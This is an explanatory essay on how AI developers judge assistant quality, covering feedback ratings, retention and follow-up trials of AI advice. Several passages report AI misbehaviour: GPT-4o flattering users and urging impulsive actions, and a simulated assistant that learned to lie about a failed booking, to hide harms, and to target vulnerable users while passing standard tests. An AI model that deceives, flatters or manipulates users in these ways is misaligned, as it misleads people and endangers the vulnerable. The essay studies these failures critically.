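OpenAI learned a similar lesson in public from an update that it withdrew. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and adds to the company's own account of the update.

In early 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,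 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and chose the handful that did best in tests of intelligence and safety. One version, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Its results also looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it.

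In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good numbers, and it chose to launch.

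The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found more serious faults, including replies that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

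That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. After users complained, OpenAI had removed the flattery that was easy to notice, but a milder form remained in the default model.

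In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure that. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI announced that problems with behaviour and personality can now block a launch, as safety problems already could. It committed to holding a model back based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to offer an early trial, in some cases, to users who want to give direct feedback.

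Users' reactions also ended the episode within four days, so it was not simply a failure of user feedback, as it is sometimes described. People in the A/B test were given HH without any announcement and mostly used or rated it one conversation at a time. After the launch, users compared examples in public, where a compliment that had pleased one person looked ridiculous next to the same compliment given to thousands of others. These users knew no more about outcomes than the people in the test, since nobody had yet had time to open a cereal café and see it fail. They were reacting to the replies, not to the results of following them, and in this case they agreed with the testers.

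### When only a few users reward harm

Many people could notice HH's flattery because it flattered almost everyone. A simulation published six months before the update had already shown a case that would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other AI models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

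Some simulated users wanted an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would have discovered the missing ticket eventually, but only after giving the rating. Other users were deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which improved their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the harmful consequences. Williams and colleagues concede that this second set-up was unrealistic.

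In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. These users were in therapy-style conversations, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage habits such as drug use in these users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test that averages over all users could also miss this behaviour, or count the extra approval from the 2% as an improvement.

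The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, with exceptions. In the booking case, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

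The study used only simulated users, which the researchers had built to reward harm, so it shows what training can do if such users exist but not how common they are. Altman later wrote that ChatGPT could cause serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. In either case, these users would be a minority, and a company could easily overlook their ratings in an average.

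### What ratings catch, and what restrains them

A company should still consider users' ratings. OpenAI still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, such as the assistant misunderstanding a question or refusing a harmless request. At Meta, users also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, and hearts were generally correlated with helpfulness. The two conflicted when Han and colleagues gave hearts more weight in training. Even in Carrell and West's study, students gave better evaluations to professors who had prepared them better for the exam.

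Another argument for using users' ratings is fairness. Companies have traditionally trained assistants on the choices of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues point out that these annotators may not share users' goals and priorities. A company that discarded users' ratings would rely more on its own idea of a good answer, and some people have good reasons for wanting encouragement.

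Other reward signals can limit the damage. OpenAI's main signal did so until the April update weakened it. Anthropic's reward model did not pick more disempowering replies as the selection became stronger. Meta's assistant lost only a little helpfulness when hearts had a small weight. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal, and a company that chooses them by A/B test will tend to increase the weight on whatever raises ratings. OpenAI's decision to let testers overrule the numbers addresses this weakness, provided the company follows it even when the numbers are very good.

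But the signals that limit the influence of user ratings are mostly immediate judgements too. An annotator who read Ruth's conversation could mark the assistant down for praising her plan without mentioning the risk, but could not know whether enough families in her town would buy home-cooked dinners. Better judges can therefore remove much of the flattery from an assistant's advice without learning which advice works.

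### Less sycophancy since 2025

Developers have reported large reductions in sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. In results compiled by the benchmark site Wizwand, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* gives GPT-4o a score of 14.5 and the two versions of GPT-5 scores of 5.2 and 4, where lower is better. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* gives preliminary results from real use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, according to the online fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026).

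These improvements were measured on tests or in samples of replies, and sycophancy still occurs in real conversations. About 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues collected in December 2025 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models with the lower scores. Where they found a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common cause was still Claude sycophantically agreeing with the user. In their sample of rated conversations, the share with any of the three risks also rose during 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate had changed.

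A company can also lose users' approval by making its AI less flattering. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI has since let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent staff a message saying that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

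## Does coming back show that the advice was good?

One advantage of return visits over ratings is that they happen later. Someone who leaves a heart has only read the reply, while someone who comes back in the third month has had time to cook the recipe, file the tax return or have the difficult talk with a brother. People tend to go back to a doctor or a mechanic who has served them well, so retention may reflect later experience that a rating given on the spot cannot. It also covers every user, including those who never leave a heart or fill in a survey.

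OpenAI made a version of this argument in August 2025, in the same statement that described less time in the product as a sign of success. It wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. The company's interests would then match the user's, because a person whom ChatGPT helps will give it more to do and keep paying for it.

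The argument assumes that people can tell whether advice helped them, and that those it helped are more likely to come back. Ruth and Dana are counterexamples. Ruth was still a subscriber in month 6 of a failing business, while Dana, who got the better advice, had little left to ask.

### Inferring usefulness from the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) tried to put the case for retention in mathematical form. They wanted recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show people, to learn what is useful to someone from when that person comes back, not from what they click. The title refers to a theory in psychology that divides thinking into a fast, impulsive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. A clickbait article appeals to System 1 and a video that improves someone's skiing serves System 2, but both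 get clicks. The researchers assume that both also bring people back, but that the effect of the clickbait fades sooner.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user visits at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *t*′))],

where the sum runs over all earlier visits *t*′. The constant μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. For each earlier visit, α₁ is the average number of further visits that its impulsive appeal triggers directly, and α₂ is the number that its usefulness triggers. Both depend on what the person saw. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two influences fade, and β₁ is the larger. In most of the simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time only 2% of the impulsive pull remained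 (e⁻⁴), compared with 37% of the useful pull (e⁻¹).

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two kinds of appeal can be told apart from a long enough record of visits alone. In their simulations, recommending items by estimated usefulness gave users the most useful items available. Recommending by engagement gave them about half as much usefulness once the two kinds of appeal conflicted even slightly.

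The method needs the two influences to fade at clearly different speeds. When the researchers made the speeds equal, their estimates of what the user wanted had very large errors. They also left out long-term addiction, where people keep coming back however bad the experience is. The method also needs a lot of data. One set of simulations used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day 280 years to produce. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. They generated all of their data from the model itself, so the simulations show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

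The model also fits advice badly because α₂ is never negative, so a useful session can add later visits but cannot remove any. If a reply solves a problem for good and saves the user ten further visits, the model gives it no value. The assumption is reasonable for a news feed, since a reader who liked today's articles will probably want tomorrow's, but much less reasonable for a question about whether to sign a lease.

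### Worse search results, more searches

Search engines had this problem long before AI assistants did, because good results also let people leave. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts now compared well with the results. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug appeared to advance both.

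To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to tell which version is better. Queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, should normally fall as the search engine improves, as long as people still find what they came for. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues made a key component of Bing's measure of success because they reasoned that satisfied users come back more often. The Bing bug is therefore evidence against measuring success by activity within a visit, and Microsoft responded by counting return visits.

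Return visits can be slow to reveal that a product has become worse. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) gave about half of 2.2 million users of a large search engine an older, worse ranking of results for 47 days in early 2011. These users needed more queries per session from the first day. But their number of sessions rose for three days before it began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, they were active on an average of 4.500 days, 0.3% less than the 4.515 days for the other users. They were no more likely to abandon the search engine.

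Judging from its *p*-value, that difference was about 0.004 standard deviations, so a company would need roughly a million users in each group to detect it reliably. It was small partly because many searches still had the same top few results. Song and colleagues also examined about 5,000 people in each group who, after the third week, searched for something that the old ranking handled much worse. Among those who had the old ranking, daily sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. They still came back, but they no longer trusted the engine with hard questions, and the share of their queries that just looked for a known site, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% to as much as 64%.

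Retention is a better measure of quality for search than for advice, because people usually see within seconds whether a search result is useful. If someone takes two years to find out that a career move was a mistake, disappointment with the advice cannot reduce their visits in the second week.

### Habit and attachment

People also return out of habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the control group. Some social media use in a given month therefore happens only because of use in earlier months.

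Some habits are good, so the researchers also measured how much of this use people did not want. They gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, with the limits taking effect the next day. Of this group, 89% used the tool, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of social media use. The estimated amount was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

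These estimates come from volunteers recruited through Facebook during the pandemic and concern minutes on social media, so they do not show how much use of AI assistants is unwanted. But a company could apply the same method by letting people choose in advance how often they want to use an assistant, then comparing those choices with their later use. Visits that people would have chosen beforehand are better evidence of value than visits alone. Allcott and colleagues also warn that overuse does not prove harm, because people can use a product more than they would like and still get a great deal from it.

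Attachment can bring people back too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff were already debating this in 2020, when an app called Replika was using the company's technology to create AI friends. Many users fell in love with these friends, and when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. These people would count as successes in a retention figure, but only studies that follow such users for months can show whether they were better off. Flattery may also bring people back. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to return to the sycophantic AI, and in A/B tests, people came back more often with the HH version of GPT-4o.

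An early attempt to train a chatbot for engagement shows how easily a company can raise retention. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on the behavior of the app's users. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one, and a third predicted both together. For each message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

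| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so these figures do not support the paper's summary, which presents higher retention as a result of longer conversations. They support OpenAI's decision to treat time spent and return visits as different things.

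Irvine and colleagues wanted their chatbots to be entertaining, and whether people come back is a reasonable measure of that. Their training selected replies in the same way whether a chatbot was playing a mentor or a fictional character, and more people came back. They did not measure whether the chatbots playing mentors gave good advice.

### Four users and two assistants

This invented example shows how the worse of two assistants can have higher retention. Each assistant advises 100 people, who fall into four groups. "Helped" and "harmed" mean better or worse off than they would have been without the advice.

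| Group | An example | Active in month 3? | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped and left | Amir disputed a wrong medical bill, won, and had nothing more to ask. | No | 40 | 15 |
| Helped and stayed | Bea follows a good study plan for a nursing exam and asks for help every week. | Yes | 30 | 35 |
| Harmed and stayed | Carlo took up day trading with the assistant's encouragement and asks it daily how to recover his losses. | Yes | 10 | 30 |
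| Harmed and left | Nina missed a visa deadline because the assistant gave her the wrong date. | No | 20 | 20 |

Assistant A helps 70 people and retains 40. Assistant B helps only 50 but retains 65, so a company that chose by retention would launch B.

The reason is easier to see in a formula. Let *h* be the share of users whom an assistant helps, *r* the share of helped users who stay, and *s* the share of harmed users who stay. Retention is then

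R = *hr* + (1 − *h*)*s*.

*r* is 43% and *s* is 33% for A, compared with 70% and 60% for B. People are more likely to stay with either assistant if its advice helped them, so a return visit is weak evidence of good advice. For example, A helped 75% of the people who stayed with it, compared with 70% of all its users. But B is better at bringing back everyone, including the people it harms. If B's users had stayed at the same rates as A's, its retention would have been 38%, and the ranking would have been correct.

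In general, if *r* and *s* are the same for two assistants, the difference in their retention is the difference in *h* multiplied by (*r* − *s*). Retention then ranks them correctly as long as helped users are more likely to stay than harmed ones. The assumption that *r* and *s* are the same is plausible when two versions differ only in how often they make mistakes that people soon notice, like Nina's wrong date. It is much less plausible when one version is more flattering or ends each reply with a question, since these changes can affect *r* and *s* directly. For problems that good advice solves permanently, *s* may even be larger than *r*, in which case retention would rank the assistants in reverse order.

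Waiting longer helps somewhat. Amir may return next year with another bill, which would be good evidence that his first visit went well. Until then, a monthly count would record him as lost.

### When return visits become a goal

Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to start tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The tracking was controversial among colleagues who had judged their work by how impressive the technology was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it.

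In October 2025, two months after OpenAI described return visits as a sign of usefulness, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees described the message to the New York Times. The message linked to the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can pursue such a goal by making its product more useful, and the memo contained other goals too. But daily active users are an even cruder measure than retention. If the average weekly user opened ChatGPT on 4.2 days a week instead of 4, the daily figure would rise by 5% with no new users, whether the extra visits came from people like Bea or people like Carlo. Agarwal and colleagues argue for learning from return visits, but they warn that a platform could increase its daily active users by making each session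 more compulsive.

In its later public statements, OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal but not return visits. When it announced plans to test adverts, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise did not mention how often people come back, although advertising gives the company a new reason to want free users to return. OpenAI had also hoped to reach a billion active users early in the year, and had passed that number by August, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented more frequent use, for a broader range of tasks, as a sign that adoption was deepening. The broader range is better evidence that the advice was good. As the search experiment showed, people who lose trust in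 a service may keep using it for easy things, so someone who returns with a new and harder kind of question probably thought the earlier answers were good, though they may have been mistaken.

Anthropic has gone further in public. *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude has no adverts, says that the time people spend and how often they return "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". It adds that the most useful conversation might be a short one that leaves nothing more to ask. It does not propose a measure of helpfulness to replace the two it criticises. Anthropic was criticising a business model that it doesn't use, though it too loses money when subscribers leave. Its research on personal guidance states that Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement", but the metric described there is sycophancy, which is a property of Claude's replies and doesn't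 show what happens to people afterwards.

### Counting finished tasks

A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring whether the assistant completed the task, as Microsoft does when it tracks successful sessions. OpenAI now gives its business customers similar advice. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argues that counting active users is no longer enough and that companies should measure "work accomplished". They should start with one kind of work and define what "done" means, such as a customer's issue resolved, a code change that passes its tests, or a contract reviewed accurately and on time. They should then sort the results into those that were ready to use, those that needed correction and those that a person had to finish.

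The main figure is the cost per successful task, which is the total cost, including staff time, divided by the number of tasks that met the standard. Suppose a firm has an assistant review 100 contracts at $2 each, pays a lawyer $10 per contract to check the results, and finds that 75 are good enough. Each success costs $1,200 / 75 = $16. If a better model costs $4 per contract and gets 95 right, each success costs $1,400 / 95 = $14.74, so the higher-priced model is cheaper to use. Unlike retention, this measure counts a problem solved in one visit as a full success.

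It works because someone other than the assistant can soon check the result. Even at work, the check is sometimes incomplete. A customer's issue may look resolved because the customer gave up, and a flaw in a contract may stay hidden until there is a dispute. Friar also suggests asking how many decisions improved because people had the right information, but she doesn't define "done" for that question. A company would need to know what people would otherwise have decided and how those decisions would have turned out.

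With life advice, an assistant can complete every task and still do harm. Ruth's assistant could have given her a resignation letter, a menu and a launch plan that she found ready to use. All three would count as successes on a measure of task completion because the assistant did what she asked, even though the most valuable advice would have been to ask for something else.

OpenAI's examples from August 2025 have the same difficulty. One user wants to prepare for a tough conversation with a boss, and OpenAI counts it as success if the user can "walk in feeling grounded and confident". The user knows whether they feel that way before the conversation starts. Another user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help this person think the question through without answering it, so there is no finished work to check.

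Many personal problems include tasks whose outcome a company can check. If someone asks for help with moving abroad, the company could find out whether the visa application was complete, on time and approved, but that wouldn't show whether the person was right to emigrate.

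## What have studies that followed AI users over time found?

Someone who emigrates on an AI assistant's advice learns whether the advice was good only after living abroad for a while. To learn how AI advice turns out, researchers have to contact people again days, weeks or months later, and several teams have done so.

Most of these studies were randomised trials, in which chance decided which AI people got, or whether they got an AI or something else. The same papers often compare people who followed advice with people who ignored it, or heavy users with light ones. These observational comparisons are weaker evidence of cause because people sorted themselves into the groups.

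### One conversation, two to three weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on everyday problems like Ruth's and Dana's. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 the team recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered 16 questions about it, and filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being.

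The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a problem within their chosen topic. These versions covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific and actionable suggestions, and whether the model had access to the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people discussed a hobby or interest. All participants repeated the questionnaires immediately afterwards. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, repeated them again and reported whether they had followed the advice.

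Of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The control group talked about hobbies, but GPT-4o gave them advice too, making about four suggestions in every ten exchanges, and 59.5% said they had followed it. Giving GPT-4o access to personal details raised adherence from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two settings made no detectable difference. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. They followed more than 60% of the advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe acted on GPT-4o's advice.

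These figures are self-reported. Some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers expected it, and people who said yes may have followed only part of it.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the gap was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so the trial detected no difference. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

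The control group had just spent 20 minutes on something they enjoyed, and Luettgau and colleagues attribute part of the early gap to a temporary lift from talking about hobbies, so the gap does not show that the advice upset people. AI conversation looked better for mood when Heffner, Qin and colleagues compared it with journaling in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025). They had 334 people chat with an AI about topics such as guilt or gratitude, while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. People were happier after chatting than after writing, especially when the topic was painful. Mood just after a conversation is still a poor guide to whether advice will work, because an hour spent facing up to a debt, for example, may be both unpleasant and useful.

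People who followed GPT-4o's advice on a problem had gained 0.11 more in well-being at the follow-up than people who ignored it. But this comparison is observational, and people who act on advice may do better anyway. In the control group, people who followed advice about their hobbies gained 0.17 more than those who did not.

### What three weeks of well-being scores leave out

GPT-4o's advice may still have been useful to people in this trial, because the questionnaires measured well-being and not whether problems were solved. They covered mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life, but not whether someone got the job interview, settled the quarrel or had the suspicious mole checked. Good advice about a pension could be worth thousands of pounds without affecting how a person slept that month.

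Three weeks is also a short time for judging advice about careers and relationships, and people who got worse advice can even have higher well-being at that point. After three weeks, Ruth would probably have scored higher than Dana, who was still in a job she wanted to leave.

The control group also limits the conclusion. Everyone talked to GPT-4o and nearly everyone could have received some advice, so the trial compares advice about problems with a pleasant chat that also contained advice. It cannot show how people would have fared with no conversation or after talking to a friend. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups was roughly back where it had started. That might mean neither conversation had a lasting effect, but both could have, since there was no group without a conversation to compare them with.

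Within these limits, the interval excludes an average gain of more than about 0.04 over hobby talk, so a single session of this kind is unlikely to have made most people much happier. An average gain of 0.02 remains possible and could matter across millions of users.

The researchers also looked for harm that an average might not show. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of people worsened enough on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety to cross the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were similar with and without personal advice. However, a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. The trial also covered one short conversation per person, in a general population, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours.

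### Business advice and profits

A business's accounts measure the value of advice more directly than a questionnaire about mood does. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and cybercafes. They randomly gave about half the owners access to a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. Both groups got regular reminders to use what they had been given.

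The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97% completed all four later surveys. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index. On average, the AI adviser improved it by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This interval rules out gains as large as the ones of around half a standard deviation in earlier experiments on writing tasks, but it is consistent with a benefit similar to that of ordinary business training.

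The average combined two different effects. Before the trial, the researchers had planned to compare owners whose businesses were doing better and worse than the median. Access to the adviser lowered performance among the weaker businesses by 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to nearly 10% of revenue or profits. It raised performance among the stronger ones by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, but the interval for that estimate just included zero. The evidence of harm to struggling owners is therefore stronger than the evidence of benefit to successful ones, even though the estimated benefit is larger. There is also strong evidence that the two effects differ. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports the same pattern.

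In the first version, the researchers thought the results differed because struggling owners had asked about harder problems, such as looming bankruptcy, but the evidence for this was weak. They now think the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different suggestions. They report in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise, which reduced their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. Stronger performers picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold sodas to waiting customers. Nobody randomised which suggestions the owners followed, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in results.

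If this is correct, an expert who graded only the adviser's replies would have missed the problem, because both groups received advice of similar quality. Usage figures would not have shown that one group was losing money, either. Owners in both groups who used the adviser for business asked roughly one question a week, and the small difference in the number of messages was not statistically significant.

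The owners reported their own revenue and profits, and they may have wanted to please the researchers. That is one reason the control group also received something meant to help. Two months is long enough to see the effect of a price cut, but it may be too short to see the effect of a new product line or a move to better premises.

### Practice grades and exam grades

In schools, the later outcome can be an exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, teachers first reviewed a maths topic, and then each class was randomly assigned to practise with GPT Base, GPT Tutor or no AI. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had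 instructions designed to protect learning. All the students then took a test without help, and the researchers repeated the cycle for four topics.

During practice, students using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the later test, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm but did not improve test scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the GPT Base students, who had unrestricted access, had used the AI as a "crutch".

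Students who used GPT Tutor did better than those who used GPT Base, both in practice and on the test. Practice grades were also far higher with either tool than without AI, but test scores showed no such advantage. An early measure can therefore be good enough for choosing between two versions of a product and still mislead about whether people should use the product at all.

In surveys, the students said they did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less, although it had. Like the calculus students who gave good evaluations to professors who prepared them badly for later courses, they had little basis for judging what they would be able to do afterwards.

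In two laboratory experiments, *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect of language models on learning. Its exploratory analyses and field study suggest that the effect depends on how students use the AI, including whether it replaces some of their own learning activities.

### Pensions and job searches

The outcome of financial advice may take decades to arrive, although it should be easy to evaluate because it is a sum of money. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. They then showed each person either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation and let them revise their choice. Of the participants, 81% did so. Nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the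 suggested change.

Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final choices. For example, if one had put 30 percentage points more into shares than the other, the final portfolios would have differed by about 11 points. The 37% figure measures adherence more precisely than asking people whether they followed the advice, but it doesn't show which recommendation was better. The aggressive one led to portfolios with different expected returns and risk, but with no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio, a measure of expected return relative to risk. The study involved no real money and didn't follow people into retirement.

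*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, calls for research on whether those judgements predict which advice people take and how their decisions turn out.

Two French projects studied job seekers, although neither tested a chatbot. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), Crépon, Frot and Gaillac worked with the public employment service, whose digital tools usually encourage unemployed people to consider a wider range of occupations. They found a large group with a different problem: these people were pessimistic, searched little and aimed low. In a large randomised experiment, a motivational message made such people search harder, raised the lowest wage they would accept, and made them more successful at finding work. An assistant that advised everyone to consider more occupations could seem sensible in every conversation and still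 fail this group.

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments in which job seekers received recommended vacancies by email. Nearly 19,000 people enrolled in the first and 31,000 in the second. The researchers recorded whether people clicked on the vacancies, applied and were hired, so they had an immediate reaction and a later result for the same recommendations. The first experiment and the core design of the second had no group without recommendations, so they compared only different ways of choosing vacancies.

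### A month of conversations

A single piece of advice may have little effect on well-being, but a daily habit of talking to an AI could have more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. At its warmest, the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while at its coldest it was formal and avoided one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, and to either personal and emotional topics or UK politics.

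After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than they did at first. A company that ran a one-day test would have correctly identified which version people preferred, but overestimated how much they would enjoy the warmer one later.

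The warmer AI also made people more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, their emotional health was no different from that of people who used the colder AI (the 95% interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), and their social health did not differ detectably. In about 23% of participants, the desire to keep using the AI grew even as they liked it less, so a return visit from one of them would be a poor sign of benefit.

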